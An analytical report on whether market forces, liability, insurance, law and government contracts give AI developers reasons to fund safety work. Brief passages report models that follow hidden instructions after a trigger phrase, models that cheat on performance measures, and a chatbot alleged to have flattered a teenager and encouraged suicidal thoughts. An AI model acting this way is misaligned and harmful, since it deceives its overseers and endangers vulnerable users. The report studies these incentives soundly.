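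Better engineering can ease the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In 2025, Anthropic published work on screening models it calls constitutional classifiers. An early version resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A later version blocked most attacks while raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it still added about 24% to the computing needed to answer requests. More precise refusals serve both safety and business, since the developer can stop more harm without losing customers whose requests are harmless.

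### How a customer's accidents become the provider's business

Most businesses that use AI rent access to a large model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and build on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows how these customers can fund a provider's safety work even when the provider pays nothing for accidents. Its example is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency prefers a safer model. It can either train the model further on its own data or pay more for one that the provider has already made safer.

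After choosing how much to invest, the provider bargains with each customer over the access fee. The customers then add their own training and compete with one another for sales.

More safety data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns. If *x* is the total amount of safety data behind a customer's chatbot, accidents cost the customer *b*/*x*^*β* for each unit it sells. The customer wants to keep the sum of its accident losses and its training costs as low as possible. It therefore aims for the level of *x* at which one more training example costs as much as it saves:

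*x* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *b* is the avoidable cost of accidents per unit sold, before any extra safety training.
- *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as safety data accumulates.
- *A* is how much the customer's profit falls when its cost per unit rises by one. It is larger in a larger market.
- *λ* is what the customer pays for each additional training example.

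When *β* is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of *bA*/*λ*, so if accidents become four times as expensive, the customer wants twice as much safety. Suppose an example costs $1 and *bA* is $900. The customer wants 30 examples, which cost $30, and still expects to lose $30 to accidents. If *b* becomes four times as large, it wants 60 examples and expects to lose $60, twice as much as before. With only the original 30 examples, it would expect to lose $120.

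How much the target rises with accident costs depends on how easily the model learns. If *β* is 2, a fourfold rise in accident costs increases the target by only about 59%, because a little more data has a large effect. If *β* is 0.5, the same rise increases the target by about 152%.

The customer does not have to supply all of this data itself, because the provider's earlier training also counts toward the target. It counts at a discount, since general training fits a travel agency's needs less well than the agency's own records do. The discount is set by an exponent *ρ* between 0 and 1, so that *n* examples from the provider count as *n*^*ρ* of the customer's own. If *ρ* is one half, 100 of the provider's examples count as 10 of the customer's.

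Suppose the provider has 40 customers like this one, pays $1 for each example and charges a flat subscription that captures half of what each customer gains. If it trains on 100 examples, every customer can buy 20 instead of 30 and saves $10. Together they save $400, and the provider collects $200 of that in higher fees. The training cost $100, so the provider is $100 better off. It invested in safety only because customers who do have something to lose will pay it to reduce their costs. The provider's return in this example is 20√*n*, the same curve as that of the profit-seeking developer with ordinary customers in the previous section, so this is one reason such a curve might exist.

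The provider stops at 100 examples because it keeps only half of the benefit. With 400 examples, each customer would save $20 and all of them together would save $800. The examples would cost $400, leaving a combined gain of $400 for the provider and its customers, compared with $300 from 100 examples. But the provider would collect only $400 in fees, just enough to cover its costs, so it has no reason to use that many. The customers would pay it to use more examples if they could act together, but each one bargains separately, after the provider has chosen the number.

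This underinvestment does not necessarily make the final product less safe. In the example, every chatbot ends up with 30 examples' worth of safety whether the provider supplies 10 or 20, because customers supply the rest, but the total cost is higher when the provider supplies fewer. The provider's decision changes the safety of the final product only when the provider does so much training that customers add none, which is more likely when it has many customers to spread the cost over.

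Competition among the customers, however, often increases their investment in safety. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each agency invests more than would be best for the industry's combined profit. Very intense competition may leave all of them with too little profit to invest much. The provider invests more in safety when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges for each piece of text processed, because the per-text charge raises the cost of every sale, which reduces sales and leaves less to share.

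Two of the model's extensions give less obvious results. If a regulator moved part of the customers' existing liability to the provider, investment in safety would stay the same. The provider would raise its fees to cover the new expense, and customers could afford the increase because their own losses had fallen. Competition from a rival provider would lower fees without changing how much either side invests, as long as switching was difficult enough to keep the providers from competing away all their profit.

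For the argument about commitment, the model supports the claim that a profit-seeking developer would pay for a good deal of refusal training and reliability work. It gives little indication of how far such a developer would go in practice, since nobody has measured *b* or *A* for real customers. It also ignores over-refusal by assuming that more safety data never makes an AI model less useful. Most importantly, it leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as data accumulates. A travel agency can estimate what bad advice about cancellations costs it each year, but it has no such estimate for an AI model that helps someone make a weapon.

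### How developers sell safety

Anthropic openly makes the commercial case for safety. In *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated information sheet from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it promises business customers that its safety measures mean "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines." These are almost exactly the losses that *b* stands for in the travel agency model.

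The sheet also uses long-term safety research as a selling point. Anthropic's researchers had shown that a model could behave normally until it received a particular phrase and then follow hidden instructions. The sheet presents this as a risk of data breaches and sabotage. It also warns that models that learn to cheat on their performance measures are liable to put short-term gains ahead of "long-term business objectives." Anthropic's sales staff evidently found the research useful, though this does not show that Anthropic did it to sell Claude.

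The customers quoted in the sheet rarely separate safety from quality. A product manager at GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, praised Claude in the same statement for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behavior and for writing accurate code. An executive at nCino, a banking software company, said that trust and security policy was one of the first things his team asked suppliers about, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. He also said the performance of the latest model had "blown our minds." Anthropic says Claude's resistance to made-up answers, abusive language and malicious instructions helped DoorDash, the food delivery company, halve the development time for a customer service system. Anthropic picked these examples, so they are better evidence of what it thinks will persuade buyers than of what buyers in general want.

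Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses would buy. Kate Jensen, who had run the company's sales, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Nick Johnston of Salesforce, a business software company, said that his customers, especially in finance and health care, had pressed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure.

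Amodei also argued that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. He said that a company that makes its money from advertising has reason to make its products addictive. If he is right, Anthropic has chosen a market in which profit alone justifies a lot of safety spending. Anthropic may have chosen it to keep safety and profit aligned, but a profit-seeking developer might choose the same market because businesses pay more than individuals.

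The other large developers make comparable offers. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, it advertised security and privacy first and promised not to train its models on customers' business data. Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, which checks text and images for harmful material, and Google Cloud sells Model Armor, which screens requests and answers for harmful content, leaked data and attempts at manipulation. Customers pay for this filtering as a separate product, which is unusually direct evidence of a commercial return. OpenAI gives developers its moderation tool for free, presumably because it makes the paid models more attractive.

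Google and Microsoft also let business customers adjust how strict many of their filters are. Filters that customers can loosen exist largely to suit those customers. Limits that a developer refuses to remove even for a good customer reveal more about the developer, because keeping them may lose the developer a sale.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before offering shares to the public, describes its legal structure as consistent with a commitment to safety and responsibility. Anthropic also told investors that its safety-focused positioning helps to attract enterprises. A company has reason to be more careful with its words when selling shares than when selling software, because investors can sue over misleading statements. The claim is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect safety to earn money, though they did not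 say how much.

The same filing shows that a position taken on safety grounds can also put off business customers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts.

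Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal business. Investors are a different audience from regulators or recruits, and they want to hear that safety is profitable. A developer motivated by both profit and safety would stress profit in a prospectus, so the commercial reasoning there does not rule out a commitment to safety.

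### What buyers rank first

Surveys of buyers give a less favorable picture of how much safety matters to a sale. Several of the best-known surveys come from venture capital firms that own stakes in the companies being compared. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked businesses in 2024 why they switched language models. Security and safety were named by 46%, slightly more than named price or performance, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI.

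Menlo's next survey gave a very different result. For *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 150 technical leaders at startups and larger companies. Heise's *Changing of the guard* reported that 61% gave performance as a reason for changing providers, 36% gave price, and only 22% gave security and compliance. Only 11% had moved to another provider in the previous year.

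*When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, an undated poll of 70 people by the research and advisory company Gartner, excluded cost from the question. Performance and accuracy came first at 36%, followed by the ability to work with existing systems at 29%. Data privacy and security came third.

| Survey | Reported by | Question | Performance | Price | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
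| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | Willison | Reasons for moving to a new model | 42% | 44% | 46% (security and safety) |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | heise | Reasons for changing provider | 61% | 36% | 22% (security and compliance) |
| Gartner, undated | Gartner | Top priority aside from cost | 36% (with accuracy) | Not asked | 23% (data privacy and security) |

The fall from 46% to 22% between Menlo's surveys may be smaller than it looks. The first survey's category mentions "safety" and the second's mentions "compliance", and the two groups of respondents may have been quite different. Still, the fall fits the idea that security has become a minimum requirement. Once every leading supplier is secure enough, customers have no need to switch for security reasons, so a question about switching will make security look unimportant. A supplier that fell below the minimum would still soon lose customers.

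Buyers give security more weight when asked about choosing a supplier than when asked about leaving one. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. It also found that buyers now evaluate AI models with the same kind of checklist they use for other software. One buyer said that all the models performed well enough for most tasks, so price had become much more important.

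If reliability is no longer scarce, a developer earns less by adding more of it, but companies still pay for it where mistakes are expensive. Kahn reported in December 2025 that Claude cost considerably more than its rivals, but that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that some companies were alarmed by their AI bills, and that one executive called the risk of customers moving to cheaper models "existential." Yet Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business customers that April, according to data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending. Customers were evidently getting something for the higher price, but these figures don't show how much of it was safety.

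Companies' actual use of AI models suggests that they chose them mostly for capability. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies. The survey was again for Andreessen Horowitz, which discloses that it has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic had gained share faster than any other leading developer since May 2025. The executives credited rapid improvements in its models, particularly in programming and data analysis, and 75% of Anthropic's customers were running its newest models. The sample was not random and may overrepresent companies that took up AI early. But an investor in OpenAI had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic's products, and performance also came first in the 2025 survey by Menlo, an investor in Anthropic.

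Reliability has another return that such rankings can miss. Businesses increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps on their own, and a mistake at one step can spoil later ones. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only about 36% of the time. A buyer who picks the model that finishes the job may give performance as the reason in a survey, while the developer would count much of the same work as reliability. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues also found that companies had become more reluctant to change models once they had built instructions and safeguards around one. A developer that wins a customer by being dependable can therefore expect to keep that customer longer.

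### Security, reliability and catastrophe

None of these surveys asked buyers what they would pay to prevent a catastrophe. "Security" in a purchasing survey generally means the supplier will keep confidential data private and outsiders cannot break into the system. "Reliability" means the model does its job. A model could be excellent at both and still help a determined user design a dangerous virus, since the bank or retailer that tested it before buying probably never asked it about viruses.

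A profit-seeking developer would provide some protection against catastrophe as a by-product of what customers buy. Kahn writes that Anthropic's customers believe it is harder to get certain outputs from Claude, including instructions for a biological weapon, leaked company secrets and hate speech. Training a model to resist manipulation can help prevent all three. But the developer would have little reason to add a safeguard that worked only against someone designing a biological virus, and even less if the safeguard annoyed customers, as keeping records of their conversations can.

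A customer cannot buy this protection for itself alone. Suppose a safeguard would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 100,000, which makes it worth $1 million to society. If a bank would bear $10 million of the loss, the safeguard is worth $100 to the bank, and the bank would receive that benefit even if it bought its AI from someone else. Neither the bank nor any other customer in its position has a reason to pay a higher fee for the safeguard. The travel agency, by contrast, gets a chatbot that gives better advice about cancellations only if it pays for one.

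Customers have one private reason to care about a supplier's safety, which is that a government might shut the model down after a disaster traced to the supplier, disrupting companies that had built their operations around it. A careful supplier could therefore be worth more to a hospital or a bank, especially now that changing models is slow and expensive. But the customer would lose only what the interruption costs it, which may be a tiny fraction of the harm to everyone else.

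## How red-teaming and safeguards reduce legal liability

Customers have little reason to pay for safety work that protects other people, but those people can sue a developer that harms them. If courts make the developer cover their losses, even a profit-seeking developer will spend money to avoid harming them. This incentive depends on victims being able to prove their claims and on the developer having enough money to compensate them.

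### From safety work to smaller legal bills

Safety work cuts legal costs most directly by preventing injuries. If red-teamers find that a chatbot becomes less cautious in long conversations, and the developer fixes the problem before release, fewer users come to harm and fewer families sue.

Red-teaming also leaves a record of what the developer tested, what it found and what it changed. The developer's lawyers can use this record to argue that it took reasonable care. The record also affects settlements, because both sides bargain based on what they expect to happen at trial. Suppose a family has a 60% chance of winning $5 million at trial, and a trial would cost each side $500,000. The family would expect to net $2.5 million and the developer to lose $3.5 million, so they might settle for $3 million. If the developer's records reduce the family's chance of winning to 30%, they might settle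 for about $1.5 million instead. Over 20 such cases, the records would save the developer $30 million.

Test records would save a developer just as much money if the testing had prevented no injuries. Extensive records are therefore poor evidence that a developer is concerned about harm, since a profit-seeking developer would want them for its lawyers. They may also lower the developer's insurance premiums or help it get insurance at all.

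### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence case in the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them a loss. One test of reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If a $1 million filter would have prevented 40 injuries averaging $50,000 each, or $2 million in all, a developer that left it out was careless. The test includes harm to outsiders as well as customers, so in theory it pushes a profit-seeking developer toward the level of care that would be best for everyone.

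Strict product liability does not depend on how careful the developer was. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the manufacturer has to prove that the risks do not outweigh the benefits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* relies on the first test.

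Reasonable care is not a complete defense to a strict liability claim, but a developer might still use test results in its defense to show that a stricter filter would also have turned away many people who were looking for help.

Courts have not settled how these rules apply to chatbots. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that companies may argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. They may also invoke Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Claimants may need to identify a safer design that was feasible, which is hard because even developers cannot say exactly why a model gave one answer and not another.

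### When test records help the other side

Testing can also produce the most damaging evidence in a lawsuit. In the 1970s, Ford's own crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. A California jury that heard about the tests awarded an injured passenger $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Punitive damages come on top of compensation. California allows them when a defendant consciously disregarded people's safety, which is much easier to prove when the defendant's own files describe the danger.

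A company's knowledge also matters when a claimant argues that it should have warned people. OpenAI asked a federal court to pause a wrongful death suit while similar cases went ahead in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, the Daily Journal reported. A company may have known that its chatbot could encourage self-harm without knowing that it could encourage violence against others.

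Developers can owe more in damages for a flaw they knew about and left alone, which gives them a reason to avoid finding problems they do not intend to fix. Suppose a flaw will cost a developer $10 million in damages if nobody at the company knows about it. Finding and fixing it would cost $4 million and remove the liability, while finding it and leaving it alone would raise the damages to $30 million. Testing would then save $6 million for a developer that fixes the flaw, but cost an extra $20 million for one that does not. Testing is thus some evidence that a developer means to fix what it finds, though in this example a developer interested only in profit would also fix the flaw.

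A developer that did not know about a danger can still be liable for negligence if a reasonable developer would have discovered it. Now that all the leading developers red-team their models, a developer that does not would have trouble convincing a court that it was careful.

US federal and California courts generally do not let claimants use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. California does allow this evidence in strict product liability cases.

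### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. In 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She blamed the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages. In 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product, because the claims concerned specific design features. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

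The case never produced a verdict. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. After the lawsuits began, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. It also barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

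By the time Character.AI barred teenagers, it faced lawsuits from several families and an inquiry by US senators. A profit-seeking company in that position might well have decided that teenage users were no longer worth the legal risk. The ban may therefore not have been a sacrifice, even though it must have lost the company some of its most devoted users.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relayed figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration. Revenue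 from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company would probably have struggled even without lawsuits.

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the winning bid for its app, brand and models was worth just over $32 million, and Disney would pay another $20 million for a license and other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that state regulators were pushing back ahead of a December court hearing and wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Safety obligations may therefore affect what the business is worth to a buyer. Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company must share what is left with its other creditors.

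### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. Much of their case concerns safeguards that did not stop the conversations. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its protections.

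On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later and then began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI was responding to Adam's death and how much to the lawsuit. Either way, the suit made it legally riskier to leave the product unchanged, which gave OpenAI a stronger commercial reason to improve its safeguards.

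The Raines' case is still in progress. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated it with 11 others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the families' motion, which covered eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. According to the National Law Review, the claimants accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without testing how its tendency to flatter and agree with users would affect their mental health. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service," which would help it argue that product liability law does not apply.

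Some of the claims come from people who were not users. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a suit by First County Bank, the executor for an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her after discussing his delusions about her with ChatGPT. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this defense, developers will have less financial reason to protect other people from their users.

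In October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced several more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The eight state suits over OpenAI's safety claims came in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states cite employees' warnings as a sign that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, along with an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A broken promise of safety spending may therefore itself create liability.

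### What insurers exclude, cover and require

Insurance could strengthen a developer's incentive to be careful, because an insurer that expects fewer claims can charge less. But many insurers are now trying to avoid AI claims altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI.

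AI exclusions have since spread through general and professional liability policies, and Lucas (2026) warned brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most of their clients had not checked for them. Many other policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over who pays. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) quoted John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty."

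A few firms that specialize in insuring AI require an assessment before they offer coverage. Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI model first and pays if it later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance to businesses that pass. Testing therefore has a direct commercial return for these firms' customers, who need it to get a policy.

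Most of these exclusions and policies concern businesses that use AI, but they also affect developers. A business whose insurer will not cover AI losses has more reason to choose a safer model, or to demand a contract that makes the developer pay for accidents. Developers also have trouble getting enough insurance themselves. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. If an uninsured developer can afford to pay a claim, it bears the full cost, so it saves that full amount by preventing the claim.

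### Why liability pays for some safety and not the rest

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in assets. Its AI models cause 10,000 ordinary injuries a year, costing $50,000 each, and have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. Each kind of harm has an expected loss of $500 million a year, and the developer could halve either risk with a suitable safeguard.

| | Ordinary injuries | Disaster |
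|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $500 million | $500 million |
| Most the developer could have to pay in a year | $500 million | $50 billion, if the disaster happens |
| Yearly value to society of halving the risk | $250 million | $250 million |
| Yearly saving to the developer | $250 million | $25 million |

Halving the risk of a disaster saves the developer only $25 million a year, because it can't pay out more than it owns. A 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion costs it an average of $50 million a year, and the safeguard removes half of that. The other $225 million of benefit goes to people the developer could never have compensated. The developer would save the same amount if the disaster were ten times as large.

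If each safeguard costs $100 million a year, a profit-seeking developer will buy the one against ordinary injuries and refuse the one against disaster. A committed developer would buy both if it valued outsiders' losses at more than about 33 cents on the dollar. Buying the safeguard against disaster would leave the developer $75 million a year worse off, so it is much better evidence of commitment than buying the one against ordinary injuries.

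The example makes the law look more effective than it is by assuming that every victim wins full compensation. If only a fifth of them did, preventing ordinary injuries would save the developer just $50 million, and it would refuse that safeguard too. A negligence rule could help a little with disasters. If installing the safeguard cleared the developer of blame, the developer would avoid the whole $50 million expected cost instead of half, but this is still less than the safeguard's price.

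Compulsory insurance could in principle close the gap. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 billion would charge at least $500 million a year without the safeguard and could charge half as much with it, saving the developer at least $250 million a year. But nobody sells cover on that scale. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The warning shows that Anthropic knows its potential liabilities could exceed the available insurance, though it isn't proof of unusual candor, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

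### Safety work that the law requires

The law requires some safety spending. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming), reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

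Complying with these laws is weak evidence that a developer cares about more than profit, because a profit-seeking developer would usually comply too. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a legal minimum raises the safety investment of companies that care only about profit. If the minimum is strict enough, they may leave the market instead.

Obeying a safety law may save a developer money even when the fines are small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a large developer might spend less by ignoring an expensive requirement and paying the fine. But breaking a safety law can also help people who sue, since courts may treat the violation itself as a failure to take care. Four of the eight cases in the motion against OpenAI include an argument of this kind. Those lawsuits and the damage to the developer's reputation may make breaking the law more expensive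 than obeying it, so compliance doesn't necessarily show a commitment to safety.

An outsider has to know what the law required of a developer at the time to tell whether its spending went beyond that. Anthropic published its first framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The law didn't require any of them to, although a company that expects regulation may act early to try to shape it. A developer that published its first framework in 2026 might only have been complying with SB 53.

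The content of a framework can still reveal something about its developer, because SB 53 largely leaves developers to decide how strict theirs will be. A developer that commits to stopping a release at a low level of risk has gone further than the law demands, and California can now fine it for breaking its own rules.

Spending above the legal minimum may still be profitable. Suppose the law requires red-teaming that costs $35 million, but a profit-seeking developer would spend $40 million even without the law, to satisfy customers and avoid lawsuits. The commercial baseline is the larger figure, so if a developer spends $60 million, only the last $20 million could be evidence of commitment to safety. If the legal minimum rose to $60 million, the same budget would provide no such evidence. If lawmakers later repealed the requirement, a profit-seeking developer would cut its budget to $40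 million, while one that had been spending $60 million by choice would have no reason to do so.

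## How safety helps and hinders sales to governments

Governments also buy AI models, and as customers they can ask for more than the law requires of every developer. Safety spending helps a developer offer the security, testing and dependable answers that officials want. But a developer that forbids uses it considers unsafe may lose the sale to one that allows them.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

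An agency's first concern is usually security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security standards for cloud services that handle federal data. Its highest level, FedRAMP High, has about 400 requirements, including rules on who can log in and how the supplier responds to a break-in. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own scale of impact levels. A company also needs a security clearance to support classified projects.

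Anthropic obtained all of these approvals. The company won a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, Claude was authorized for FedRAMP High and for impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified work. Stronger security may also make a model harder to steal, which benefits everyone. A profit-seeking developer would pay for that security anyway, because it can't enter this market without it.

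M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. AI is high-impact when an agency bases decisions mainly on its output and those decisions significantly affect people's rights or safety. A second memorandum issued that month, M-25-22, requires agencies to write such conditions into their contracts. A developer that has already red-teamed its model and measured its errors can reuse much of that work to meet those conditions. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

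A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, calls for models that are truthful and politically neutral. Reliability work helps with accuracy, but refusal training could count against a developer if officials think a refusal reflects the developer's politics.

Refusals can also hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. The agency studies dangerous diseases, so its staff have good reasons to ask questions that a model should refuse to answer for a stranger. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model suitable, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

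The Pentagon's demand for freedom of use is harder to reconcile with a developer's safety rules. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this can still test its model and make it more reliable, but it can't forbid a lawful use.

### Anthropic's two limits

Until 2026, Anthropic's limits on military use did not stop it from selling to the Pentagon. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

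However, there is little sign that the Pentagon was paying for Anthropic's attention to safety. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling that summer. The Pentagon announced xAI's award less than a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler in public posts.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before Claude could be added to a new military AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Anthropic's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but the company kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Chief executive Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not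 account for what AI makes possible.

Amodei's argument about weapons was partly about reliability, which military buyers also value. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding whether the model was reliable enough. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

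Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The effects quickly spread beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut off Claude. An Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

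Anthropic gave that estimate while asking a court for help, so it had reason to emphasize the damage. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. The judge replied that a preliminary injunction, which had blocked the measures since March 26, had limited the harm.

If refusing carried even a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in revenue, the expected loss was $200 million, as much as the Pentagon agreement could have paid over its full two years. Anthropic knew of the threat when it refused, so the refusal is much better evidence of commitment than its security approvals are. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic may have doubted that Hegseth would follow through, expected to win in court, or valued the publicity and the loyalty of its staff.

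### What the government was punishing

Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also found that the designation exceeded Hegseth's authority under the military purchasing law he had cited, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

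Anthropic had separately challenged a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that challenge two to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing authorized tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

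On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

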